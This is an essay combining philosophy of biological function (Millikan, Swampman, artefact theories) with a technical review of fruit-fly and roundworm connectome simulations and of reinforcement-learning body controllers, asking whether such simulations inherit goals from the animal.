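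A copy made for human reasons may still inherit functions from its original. In *Functions and mental representation*, Sebastián (2016) imagines scientists who map the DNA of the philosopher Donald Davidson, build a duplicate of it in the laboratory and put it into a cell, which grows into a man called Dollyman. Sebastián allows that someone who thinks functions depend on history can say Dollyman has Davidson's functions, because Dollyman is a copy. He compares this to a machine that repaints Picasso's *Guernica* from a list of the brushstrokes. A connectome is rather like such a list, so recording a brain as data before copying it need not break the line of descent.

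But Dollyman's heart pumps blood, which keeps Dollyman and the heart itself in existence. When Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly reaches an odour source, this does nothing to keep its sugar pathway in existence. The emu's wing may be a closer comparison, since it descends from wings that evolved for flight but no longer has flight as its function. To handle such cases, Neander and Alexander Rosenberg propose tracing a trait's lineage and dividing it wherever selection for the effect starts or stops. Their procedure would seem to divide the sugar pathway's lineage at the scan. The simulated pathway would then descend from a feeding circuit but no longer have feeding as its function.

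### Functions that come from the makers

Under Millikan's other condition, an item can derive its function from whatever produced it. For example, a sea otter pup learns what to eat from its mother, through a mechanism whose general function is to make the pup eat what she eats. If she eats sea urchins, the new state in the pup's brain has the derived function of getting the pup to collect sea urchins. Millikan thinks the things people make derive functions from human purposes in a similar way. A simulated fly would then have a function even if it inherited none from the insect. That function would depend on its makers' purposes, which might be to test a hypothesis about the wiring or to impress investors.

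Some philosophers put more weight on the maker. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a group of theories on which an artefact is whatever its original author intended it to be. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* points out that the intended function also sets the standard for malfunction. That standard can differ sharply from the fly's. Suppose a team wants to know whether the wiring alone will produce feeding, and the simulated fly stands next to a drop of sugar and ignores it. The program has still worked as an experiment. If a company only wants a video that will attract money, a fly that drinks convincingly is a success even if an animator positioned every leg.

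Intentions alone cannot settle whether a simulation has goals, because people can intend a thing to do what it cannot do. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga discusses such "phantom functions", a term he takes from Beth Preston. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for warding off the evil eye, and in 2013 a man announced a machine for bringing the future to the present. Someone could also write a program for giving a dead fly a second life. The program would have that function whether or not any program could perform it, so a simulation's stated purpose is no evidence that the fly's appetite survives inside it.

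Objects can also persist partly because of effects that nobody planned. Artiga's example is a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity without anyone intending it to. Similarly, laboratories might keep copying one fly model mainly because it helps them win grants, even though everyone involved believes they chose it for its accuracy. Artiga therefore holds that a clear case of artefact function requires both that objects of that type have been reproduced partly because they do the job and that somebody in control designs or uses this particular object to do it.

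### Popa's argument about artificial life

Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, argues that the biological explanation of purpose does not carry over to artificial creatures. Biologists can explain an animal's behaviour by how that behaviour benefited earlier members of the species. Artificial creatures have no evolutionary history, so an explanation of what their behaviour is for must ultimately refer to somebody's research agenda. If their autonomy differed from an animal's only in degree, the same kinds of explanation should be available for both. Popa concludes that their autonomy is an extension of human agency, and that people who study it may learn little beyond what they put in.

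Programs that evolve their creatures are an obvious difficulty. Popa discusses a graphics system by Karl Sims in which a person picked the most attractive images and bred the next generation from them. The human goal is plain there. But a program can also select automatically, as when Albantakis's animats evolved to catch small blocks. Popa answers that such creatures survive because they meet a criterion the programmer set, not because of an effect of their traits. This is not very convincing, since they meet the criterion through the effects of their traits. Popa is more convincing about where the criterion comes from, since the animats' blocks matter only because an experimenter decided to score them.

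Domesticated animals raise a similar problem. Dairy cows give more milk than their calves need because people bred them to, yet giving milk is surely a biological function. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma suggests reversing the account, so that cows domesticated humans by favouring adults who could digest milk. Popa replies that breeders, unlike cows, had intentions, and that they put traits already shaped by natural selection to their own use.

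Popa's reply about cows fits a connectome simulation better than the main argument does. The simulated sugar pathway has an evolutionary history, because millions of years of fly evolution, not researchers, determined which neurons it connects. The premise that a simulation has no such history is true of the parts that people wrote, such as the rule by which Minnick and colleagues' fly turns towards an odour. Popa's example of xenobots fits even better. These are small living machines that scientists assembled from the cells of frog embryos to do jobs such as moving objects, following designs produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The cells evolved to build frogs, and Popa sees a clash between that function and the one the scientists planned.

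### When the two functions conflict

Millikan's theory allows a thing to have both kinds of function. In her example of a dog that fetches the newspaper, the dog's mouth is for carrying things because of selection, and for carrying newspapers in particular because of training. These two functions are compatible, but the two kinds would conflict if a researcher switched off a simulated fly's sugar neurons to see what it would approach without them. If the fly then walked straight past the sugar, the experiment would succeed and the feeding circuit would fail. Both can be true because the two functions set different standards for the same walk.

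The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* report her view that people also have many purposes, which can conflict, and that no clear line separates their deliberate purposes from those of an eye blink. A conflict is therefore no reason to reject one of the purposes, but the theory does not determine which one is really the fly's. The inherited function, if there is one, belongs to a pathway, while the researcher's purpose covers the whole program, including its failures.

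We also can't settle the question by asking which purpose determines the simulated fly's behavior. Its next action depends on its present wiring, its input and any changes to the code. If someone who had never seen a fly typed in the same program, the simulated fly would walk in exactly the same way.

### Swampman

Davidson described a case like this in 1987, and Sebastián quotes it. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and moves into his house, where he appears to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell him from Davidson.

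On the selected-effects account, Swampman's heart is not for pumping blood, because it does not descend from earlier hearts. According to teleosemantics, he does not want or believe anything either, at least when he first appears. He may go to the refrigerator, but he has no desire for food. Many people think this refutes teleosemantics.

Millikan accepts the consequence. When a similar accidental double scratches where it itches, she says, the scratching has no proper function. She compares such cases to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She argues that nothing so well organised has ever existed in the real world without the appropriate history, so organisation is a reliable sign of purpose. But organisation isn't what makes something purposeful, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acid but isn't what makes something an acid. Papineau defends the theory in a similar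 way. He compares it to the discovery that water is H₂O, which isn't refuted by an imaginary liquid that merely behaves like water.

Sebastián tries to block this reply with a case that breaks no law of nature. A computer generates random digits and converts them in pairs into the four letters of DNA. A synthesiser builds the DNA, which is put into a cell. Nearly every attempt fails, but one could produce a human baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. He grows up and earns a PhD. One day he goes into a shop for what he takes to be strawberries, finds that they are raspberries and buys peaches instead. If we can fully explain this without attributing desires and a mistaken perception to him, we can explain our own shopping without them too. If we can't, then desires and perceptions don't require an evolutionary history.

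This is a strong argument against making history necessary for every desire, but basing goals on present structure alone also raises a problem. Millikan distinguishes proper functions from what she calls Cummins functions, after the philosopher Robert Cummins, which are the contributions that parts make to some ability of a whole system. Randoman's heart and Swampman's heart both have Cummins functions, and so does a simulated sugar pathway. But these functions depend on which ability someone chooses to explain. Clouds have the function of making rain in an explanation of the water cycle, yet a cloud that makes no rain has not malfunctioned. Anyone who bases goals on present structure alone still has to find a standard by which the system can fail, perhaps in self-maintenance.

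Swampman is also a poor model for brain emulation. He resembles Davidson by coincidence, whereas people would make an emulation by copying an original brain, as *Everything and More* describes. The scan would connect an emulated fly to the original fly's history, which Swampman lacks with Davidson, although the emulation would not be made of flesh as Swampman is. Someone who denies that Swampman has goals because he isn't a copy of anything therefore cannot deny that the emulation has goals for the same reason.

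### Learning and inherited purposes

Even Swampman would soon acquire a history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Papineau and Fred Dretske both allowed that learning can create functions within a lifetime. Justin Garson has argued that the brain could also create them by keeping some connections rather than others. If Swampman tries several routes to the shop and keeps the one that works, his habit of taking it exists because it got him there.

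A simulated fly with fixed synapses can't acquire functions in this way. If its synapses could change, and it came to approach an odour because approaching had led to sugar, the new habit would have its own history inside the program. What counted as success would still depend on the source of the teaching signal. The fly's ancestry would have partly determined it if the signal came from the copied taste neurons, whereas the programmer would have chosen it if the signal came from a line of code that added a point for each odour source.

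Abram Demski uses learning to defend a version of the historical view in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. Swampman's thoughts may mean nothing at first, but his brain soon starts adjusting them to fit his surroundings. Demski distinguishes between testing whether some process actually optimised a thing and testing whether its structure merely looks optimised. Under the second test, Swampman's thoughts would be meaningful immediately, but drifting gas particles that happened to spell "1+1=2" would also have stated a truth. Demski regards the choice between the two tests as fairly open.

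The same essay considers how purposes pass from one thing to another. A hammer gets its purpose from people. A language model gets its purposes from a training algorithm, which got them from people, whom evolution shaped. If every purpose comes from an earlier one, it is hard to see where the first came from. Demski suspects that there is no special "original" kind of purpose to find. Purpose could instead have arisen gradually.

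A simulated fly has two such chains, one through the mapped insect and one through the researchers. Since both lead back to natural selection, it is more useful to ask which chain explains a particular behaviour than whether the simulation's purposes ultimately come from evolution. The insect's chain mainly explains the link between sugar and the proboscis, while the researchers' chain explains a hand-written turning rule.

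### Three cases

The accounts give different results for an exact emulation of a fly, a rough model, and a network whose connections someone has shuffled.

| What gives a system its purposes | Exact emulation | Rough model | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent by copying | The fly's | The fly's, in a defective copy | Only those of parts the shuffle left intact |
| Effects that still help to keep the copy in existence | The fly's, but only where they still do this | The same | None from the fly's wiring |
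| The makers' intentions | Whatever they built it for | Often to test a hypothesis | To serve as a comparison |
| Present organisation | The same as the living fly's | Those its organisation can support | Those it can still support |

A rough model is a difficult case for descent by copying. Millikan lets malformed items keep their functions, so a model isn't necessarily disqualified by missing parts, such as the escape-jump connection that Minnick and colleagues had to add by hand. They were repairing an escape circuit if the simulated circuit had already inherited that function, and designing one if it hadn't. Millikan doesn't say how much a copy can leave out, and she denies that resemblance could settle this, since a piece of driftwood that looks like an oar isn't therefore an oar.

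How much of a shuffled network is still a copy of the fly's wiring depends on what the researchers shuffle. If they change only the synapse counts, the network still preserves which neurons were connected in the fly, and that part remains a copy. If they also reassign the connections, the network loses the arrangement that helped the fly's ancestors find food. If it still finds its way to an odour, that arrangement can't explain its success, though someone who judges goals by present organisation could credit it with the same goal. A random shuffle could also, though this is extremely unlikely, put every connection back where it was. The result would behave exactly like the unshuffled network but would not be a copy of it, just as random brushstrokes that happened to match *Guernica* would not be a copy of the painting.

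## Experiments that run the fly's wiring without training it

Researchers shuffle the connections in a simulated network to find out which of its responses depend on the real wiring. This works best on untrained networks, because training can make very different networks perform the same task. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model that most untrained fly simulations build on. It simulates 127,400 neurons from the brain of one female fly.

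### From sugar to the proboscis

The model neurons are of a type called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each has a voltage v and a synaptic input g, both in millivolts, which change over time (in milliseconds) according to two equations:

20 dv/dt = g − (v + 52)

5 dg/dt = −g

The 20 sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest, and the 5 sets how quickly the input fades. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses changes the target's g after 1.8 milliseconds, adding 0.275 if the connection is excitatory and subtracting 0.275 if it is inhibitory. The target fires if its voltage reaches −45. Its voltage then returns to −52, and it can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

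A spike arriving through ten excitatory synapses raises g by 2.75, but this fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 0.43 millivolts, and a resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make it fire. Most neurons in the model therefore fire only when many spikes reach them within a few hundredths of a second.

To simulate a taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the mouthparts fire at random moments, at an average rate they chose. These neurons excite others in the next layer, such as G2N-1. Activity then spreads to cells such as Roundup, which connect directly to motor neurons and excite MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The model has no muscles, so the researchers took firing in MN9 to mean that the proboscis would probably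 extend.

Only a small part of the model brain responds to sugar. When the sugar neurons fire at 10 spikes per second, 45 neurons respond, and at 200 spikes per second, 455 do. Sugar on one side excites the MN9 motor neuron on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way living flies curve the proboscis towards food. This asymmetry follows from which taste neurons are firing and how they connect, although it looks like aiming.

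### How good the predictions are

Shiu and colleagues set the model's one free parameter, the weight of a synapse, so that sugar input at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The response to sugar therefore isn't a prediction, and the model has to be judged on other results.

Researchers compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct. The experiments included a screen that used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one at a time, to see whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and ten did. It predicted no movement for the other 95, and four of those lifted it. But because 92 of the 106 types didn't lift the proboscis, predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87% on the screen. On the predictions outside the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

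The percentage understates some of the successes. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e drove attraction. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated the neurons in living flies. The flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution but still extended it to a strong one. The model also did well on antennal grooming, though nobody had tuned it for that. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would drive it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

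The model's mistakes mostly have identifiable causes. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one changes nothing. This may be why the model wrongly predicted no response to a neuron called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also assumes that glutamate, a chemical many fly neurons release, is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

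Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the synapse counts. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real counts, but in only one of 100 with shuffled counts. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, explains that such comparisons can be unfair because modellers choose values for unknown quantities that make the real wiring work, then use the same values for the shuffled networks. In Liu's simulation of odour learning, one part of the real wiring performed nine percentage points better than a shuffled version, even when each had its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with recordings from flies, the shuffled version performed nine points better. Other results, such as the need for the real connections in the fly's internal compass, held under every method of comparison. Shiu and colleagues' test therefore shows that shuffling breaks the feeding response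 at the weight they chose, but not that it would do so at every weight.

Other modelling choices affect what sugar does elsewhere in the brain. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) removed every connection of fewer than five synapses and changed the signs of 44 neurons. This version fully reproduced eight of 13 benchmark results from the original model, partly reproduced three and failed to reproduce two. Sugar still produced the feeding response, but it did not activate the dopamine neurons whose reward signal would teach a fly that sugar is worth finding. However, Asis cites other researchers who had used Shiu and colleagues' model to trace sweet taste to those neurons.

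### Fifteen pathways

Minnick and colleagues applied the same equations and weight to the female brain-and-cord map. Before attaching a body, they tested 15 pathways with known roles in living flies, using criteria they had written down in advance. They activated the neurons at the start of each pathway and measured the firing of its target. To pass, a pathway had to raise the target's firing clearly above its level without activation and match a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. The effect also had to fall by more than half in a rewired network, where every neuron had the same number of connections but random partners.

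Seven pathways passed: the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter tastes, two visual pathways for escape, two for steering, and one for grooming with the front legs. The sugar response barely worked, with MN9 firing 1.9 times per second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times per second, and not at all when they fired 100 times per second or less. Muñoz Arias got about 20 spikes per second from the same animal's map with the same weight, and about 91 from the brain map that Shiu and colleagues had used. The two versions of the female map contain different selections of cells and synapses, which may explain some of the difference.

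These are the eight pathways that failed or passed only with conditions:

| Neurons activated | Role in the living fly | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar sensors on the legs | Extending the proboscis | No response in MN9 |
| LC4, a visual type, alone | Escape | No response at the planned input rate, but a response at twice that rate |
| LC16, a visual type | Retreat | No response in the legs |
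| LC10a, a visual type | Courtship | A response, but the rewired network gave one too |
| Giant fibre | Escape jump | A response only after the researchers added an electrical connection |
| DNa01 | Turning | A pass only with background activity, and only from the left |
| DNp09 | Walking, running or freezing | Less leg activity, where they had predicted more |
| MDN | Walking backwards | A response in the legs, but their measure could not detect its direction |

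The results suggested that a pathway works if it supplies about 2% or more of its target's input synapses. The neurons that relay sugar signals from the mouthparts supply 7.6% of MN9's input, while those that relay them from the legs supply only 0.02%. The rule is rough, since LC4 supplies 2.2% of the giant fibre's input and still needed a higher firing rate. Minnick and colleagues also point out that the 2% cutoff depends on the model's weight and threshold.

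A pathway can pass the test and still produce the wrong behaviour. Both steering pathways passed because activating them on one side increased leg activity on that side. When the network controls the body, this increase turns the fly away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards it. A living fly can turn by reducing activity on one side, but a network that starts silent has no activity to reduce. When every neuron received random background input of 2 spikes per second, one of the steering types, DNa02, did reduce activity on its own side, but the effect just missed the threshold. The same input weakened the sugar response so much that it no longer passed.

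### Connections missing from the map

The giant fibre's failure is the clearest case of missing data, because the map omits the electrical synapses (gap junctions) that help the fibre drive the jump muscle's motor neuron. Minnick and colleagues added connections of several strengths, and the weakest that worked raised the giant fibre's share of the motor neuron's input to 7.9%.

Muñoz Arias added a one-way junction that raised the motor neuron's voltage by 10.5 millivolts after each giant-fibre spike. The motor neuron then fired after every spike, but this was almost guaranteed, because a resting neuron in this model needs a rise of only 7 millivolts to fire. Both repairs relied on prior knowledge that the pathway should produce a jump.

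Leaving out gap junctions, the electrical connections between neurons, also disrupts simulated smell. Some neurons in the fly's first smell centre excite their neighbours largely through these junctions. The map shows only their chemical synapses, and treating these as ordinary excitation makes the simulated activity spread out of control. In Minnick and colleagues' network, any odour activated about 68% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom-body neurons that encode odours, compared with 5 to 10% in a fly. Once started, the activity continued even without an odour.

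Researchers have dealt with this in three ways. Minnick and colleagues reduced the strength of these connections to 15% in one version of their model, Muñoz Arias removed them, and Asis made them inhibitory and multiplied the strength of a later connection by eight. Each change makes the odour response more like a fly's, but they can't all reproduce what the missing gap junctions do. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions among the features whose importance for a faithful emulation is still poorly understood.

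### Which responses depend on the wiring

Muñoz Arias shuffled both the female and male maps in five ways. The table shows the results for four responses. A dash means Muñoz Arias does not report a separate result.

| What the shuffle changed | Sugar activates MN9 | Leg resists a push | Leg rhythm | Looming triggers take-off (male) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, across the whole nervous system | No | – | – | – |
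| Targets, within a broad class of neurons | No | – | – | – |
| Targets, within a cell type | Yes | More weakly | Mostly lost | Yes |
| Targets, within a cell type and leg segment | – | – | Partly or mostly kept | – |
| Synapse counts only | Barely or not at all | More weakly | Lost | Yes |

Feeding therefore depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but not on which individual cells of each type connect. This suggests that the response comes more from the species than from the individual fly.

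The resistance reflex depends on finer details of the wiring. Muñoz Arias pushed on a simulated leg joint for a fifth of a second. Sensors in the leg activated the motor neurons that oppose the movement. The joint moved 27% less in the male simulation and 12% less in the female than it did with the motors off. The reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. Shuffling the network's connections usually weakened it, although with the simplest actuator the female's reflex was no stronger than in the shuffled networks.

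This is a small example of correcting for a disturbance, but part of the correction comes from the interface. When Muñoz Arias kept the wiring the same but swapped the settings that determine which sensors respond to which movement, the motors assisted the push instead of opposing it.

The leg rhythm needed a different model. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) found a circuit in the nerve cord that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Living flies seem to have such a circuit too, since even headless flies can walk, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. Muñoz Arias's spiking networks produced a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. When he replaced individual spikes with smoothly changing firing rates, as Pugliese and colleagues had, an average of more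 than five of the six leg circuits oscillated in the male, and three in the female.

The evidence on looming is weaker than Muñoz Arias suggests. He lists take-off among the male responses that need the real wiring, but it survived in all 30 runs with targets shuffled within cell types and all 30 with shuffled synapse counts. Take-off may still depend on how cell types connect to each other. He counts a take-off when a detector he wrote registers two giant-fibre spikes within ten milliseconds or enough activity in two other escape neurons. He chose the two-spike rule after a one-spike version gave false alarms. The detector responded to an expanding disc and never to a receding one, but it also responded in 18 of 20 runs to a rotating striped drum, which is no threat to a fly.

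The result also depends on which connections the shuffle leaves unchanged. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) first found that random wiring evolved better performance than a compressed version of the fly's wiring. But the shuffle had also rewired the connections between sensory and motor neurons, creating a shortcut, and the comparison changed when Park kept those connections fixed. With only five shuffled networks, the real network will fall outside their range by chance one time in three, so Muñoz Arias relies on results that agree across several kinds of shuffle and both maps.

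### Standing, walking and flying

Neither map produced a fly that could stand. Muñoz Arias found that the simulated body sat no higher with the network controlling its legs than when it was limp. The front legs often alternated as they should, but the six legs never coordinated, and the fly tipped over. In free flight, it tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. When he imposed a roll, the halteres, small organs that sense rotation, activated muscles that opposed it. But this didn't steady the fly once its own movements affected what the halteres sensed.

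The bodies walked or flew steadily only with a stand-in controller, which for flight was one that other researchers had trained. The fly's wiring could then direct the controller. Activating a descending neuron called DNa04 turned either simulated fly towards that neuron's side at about 400 degrees per second.

The fly's real wiring may still be capable of coordination. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts may not reliably show how strong connections are, that the gap junctions and chemical modulation missing from the models may matter, and that the simulated body may be inaccurate. Air and friction, for instance, stop its rotation in flight much faster than they stop a real fly's. In the current models, though, the wiring corrects a disturbance at one joint but can't correct the whole animal's posture.

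### Differences between the two flies

Both maps produced the feeding response, some form of the resistance reflex, and turning in flight, but they differed in many other ways. A looming stimulus triggered take-off only in the male. A rotating drum made the male turn in both directions but the female only to the right, probably because the map of her left visual system is incomplete.

Muñoz Arias traced one difference between the male and female simulations to particular connections. In the male, signals from the halteres could drive the flight muscles without a command from the brain, producing enough lift for 1.3 times the fly's weight. In the female, the excitatory paths involved were 4 to 20 times weaker, and the signals could not drive the muscles on their own. Removing three relay neurons from the male network reduced the activity of one group of flight motor neurons by 31%, which supports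 this explanation.

Even so, the living animals may not differ in this way. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, found that two reconstructions of the compass circuit can differ about as much as two individual flies do. Anyone claiming that a simulation had inherited a particular fly's tendencies would need to rule out mistakes in tracing that fly's neurons.

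### Reflexes without internal goals

The feeding response is the best candidate for something a simulation inherits from the fly, but it doesn't require an internal goal, because each step from sugar to MN9 is just neurons exciting other neurons. Escape doesn't require one either, since a signal can pass from the eyes to the jump muscle without anything in the network representing safety.

Shiu and colleagues silenced 200 neurons one at a time to find which ones MN9's response depends on. This sometimes weakened the response. To find an internal goal, they would have had to change a neuron's activity and see the fly pursue something else, which their test could not show because it measured only MN9.

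An untrained network could hold an internal goal in principle. In the equations, each neuron's voltage and input fade within about a tenth of a second, but a loop of neurons can keep itself active for longer, as happens in simulations of the fly's compass, and such a loop could store a direction to walk in. Minnick and colleagues' steering test included PFL3 neurons, which carry steering commands from the region that contains the compass. But they activated these neurons directly, so the test shows that a steering command can reach the legs, but not that the network can set the direction itself.

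No need controls the feeding response either. Shiu and colleagues note that hunger in living flies acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons, and on some neurons in the next layer. In the simulations, the experimenter sets the firing rate of the sugar neurons. The experimenter could lower that rate to imitate a fly that has just eaten, but the experimenter would then be the one deciding that the fly was full. At a given rate, the network responds to sugar in the same way however much the fly is supposed to have eaten.

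The response can also be absent when food is present. A living fly extends its proboscis when its feet touch sugar. When Muñoz Arias let two simulated flies walk onto sugar, the signal from their feet never reached MN9 in either fly, so they did not try to eat, although they reliably extend the proboscis when sugar touches the mouth. The paths from the legs are longer than those from the mouthparts and at least 20 times weaker for each sensory neuron.

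## Simulated animals trained on a reward that researchers chose

Neither fly map could keep a simulated body on its feet, so researchers who want a walking fly usually train its controller. In reinforcement learning, the controller begins by moving the body more or less at random. The reward function scores each step, and over millions of steps the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. It tries to maximise not each reward separately but the total

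r₀ + dr₁ + d²r₂ + d³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and d is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A controller can therefore learn to slow down before a bend, losing some reward now to avoid a crash later.

A reward for moving forward quickly is easy to write, but *Embodied sensorimotor control* points out that a body learning by exploration alone may find an unnatural way to move. Researchers who want lifelike movement often use imitation learning instead, which trains the controller to copy recordings of an animal. Imitation learning can still use a reward. *MIMIC-MJX*, a system for training simulated flies, rats and other animals, bases its reward on how closely the body's position, orientation, joint angles and limb tips match the recording.

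### A fly that follows a recorded path

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, trained a detailed simulated fly body in this way. They built it from microscope images of female flies, with 67 rigid parts and 102 directions in which the joints can move. For walking, they used about 80 minutes of video, cut into about 16,000 clips. The camera filmed from above, so they estimated the height of the body and the arc of each step from a separate video. For flight, they had 53 seconds of recordings from a larger species of fruit fly, half of which were mirror images of the other half.

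The controller is an ordinary artificial neural network that uses none of the fly's wiring. It receives simulated signals about the body's posture and motion, and a command for how the body should move and turn next. During training, this command came from the path of a real fly. The walking controller earned the most reward when the body stayed on that path and its legs matched the real fly's. The flight controller could find its own wing movements by making small changes to a built-in wingbeat, as long as the body followed the path.

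The controller flew accurately on 56 paths that it had not practised, with a median error of 0.25 millimetres in position and less than five degrees in orientation. The walking fly kept at least three feet on the ground, and more at slower speeds, as real flies do. Some of what it learned was not in the reward. Vaxenburg and colleagues didn't reward gripping, because they had no measurements of how strongly a fly's feet stick to the ground, but the controller still learned to grip with the feet that were on the ground. It also adjusted its front legs more in left turns than in right turns, which real flies don't do.

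Training rewarded the simulated fly for following a real fly's path, and feeding and survival did not affect the reward. It would receive just as much reward for following a path that led away from food. About two-thirds of the original flight recordings show flies dodging a looming shape. The living flies swerved because something seemed about to hit them. The simulated fly's flight controller receives no visual input, so it makes the same swerve only because the path it is commanded to follow turns there.

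Vaxenburg and colleagues also trained the fly to use its eyes by adding a second network that issues commands to the flight controller. The fly earned reward for keeping a set speed and height over bumps or through a winding trench. Hitting the ground or a wall ended the attempt and all further reward, so the controller learned to avoid collisions. The lost reward affects only how training adjusts the network, though the fly may appear to have something to lose.

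### A reward is not yet a goal

The reward function is part of the training program, so researchers can delete it after training and the simulated fly will behave exactly as before. Vaxenburg and colleagues also trained a network called a critic to predict future reward, but the fly doesn't use the critic when it moves. We therefore can't conclude that the controller represents the reward or tries to obtain it just because a reward shaped it.

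The steering command is a better candidate for an internal goal because it specifies an outcome, and changing it sends the fly somewhere else. But in the path-following tasks, the command comes from outside, like the setting on a thermostat. In the visual tasks, people supply only the desired speed and height, and the second network computes the steering commands from these and what the fly sees. Those commands are internal states that specify where the body should go next, but they are very short-lived goals, and they serve a speed and height that people chose.

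A trained controller may steer by something other than what the reward measured. Suppose a simulated fly always trained at the same speed and earned reward for staying at a certain height. It might learn to keep the ground moving past its eyes at a constant rate, which at a fixed speed has the same effect. If it then flew faster, it would climb to keep that rate constant, although the reward had never favoured climbing. Vaxenburg and colleagues varied the speed and height during training, which makes this particular confusion less likely. But if two quantities always changed together in training, you can't tell from a high score which one the controller tracks.

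### Training a controller laid out like a brain

FlyGM, the controller in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, moves the same body but has the connections of a fly's brain. Each model neuron's state is a set of 32 numbers. Sensory information enters through the sensory neurons, and every neuron then adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse count and by whether the connection excites or inhibits. A small network, shared by all the neurons, uses this total to calculate each neuron's new state.

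Training adjusts the shared network, the interface, and a set of numbers describing each neuron, but it does not change the connections or their weights. The map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so the readout has to perform much of the cord's function.

FlyGM's developers first trained it to imitate Vaxenburg and colleagues' controllers, which had learned from recordings of flies, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. It learned to start walking from rest, walk straight, turn, and fly. The developers gave the same training to several other networks, including a version of the fly's brain rewired in the same way as Minnick and colleagues' comparison network, a network with entirely random connections, and a conventional layered network with more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. The table shows how many degrees the walking body's direction was from the target.

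| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at about 230° per second | Turning at about 400° per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real connections, with synapse counts and signs | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Real connections only | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired connections only | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random connections only | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Conventional network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

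The rewired and random networks had no synapse counts or signs, so the fairest comparison is with the version of FlyGM that also lacks them. In that comparison, the real pattern of connections reduced the error by about two to three degrees. Adding synapse counts and signs made little difference to walking straight, but reduced the error in the sharpest turn by nearly three more degrees. Because no rewired network had them, it isn't clear whether this benefit depends on the real wiring.

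FlyGM also learned to imitate in fewer training updates than the other networks. The real wiring evidently made the task easier to learn, but researchers chose the task. The rewired network followed the same paths almost as accurately because it had the same training. Researchers have also trained a worm's wiring to make a fly's body walk, as the next section describes.

### A worm fitted to neural recordings

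The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. OpenWorm, a collaboration that began in 2011, set out to simulate the worm's cells and tissues in enough detail for its behaviour to emerge from them (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). This approach requires no reward. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated neurons drive the body without receiving sensory signals back from it. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't correct its course towards food or anything else.

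Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model by Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in which a simulated worm's brain controls its body and receives sensory feedback as the body moves. The model includes 136 of the worm's neurons, with detailed shapes and 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electrical current into and out of a cell. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings. They set the strengths of the connections by searching for values that made the neurons' activity rise and fall together as it does in living worms.

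The mean squared error between the simulated and recorded correlations was 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the match is fairly loose. The simulated worm still zigzagged towards an attractive substance, as living worms do. Removing the model's synapses or gap junctions disrupted the worm's forward movement.

Zhao and colleagues chose where to put the attractant, but they tuned the worm's connections to match neural activity, not to reduce its distance from food. The worm's movement toward the attractant is therefore better evidence of an inherited tendency than a fly's success at following a path it was rewarded for following. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because many combinations of connection strengths might produce similar correlations. The movement also depends on the model's interface.

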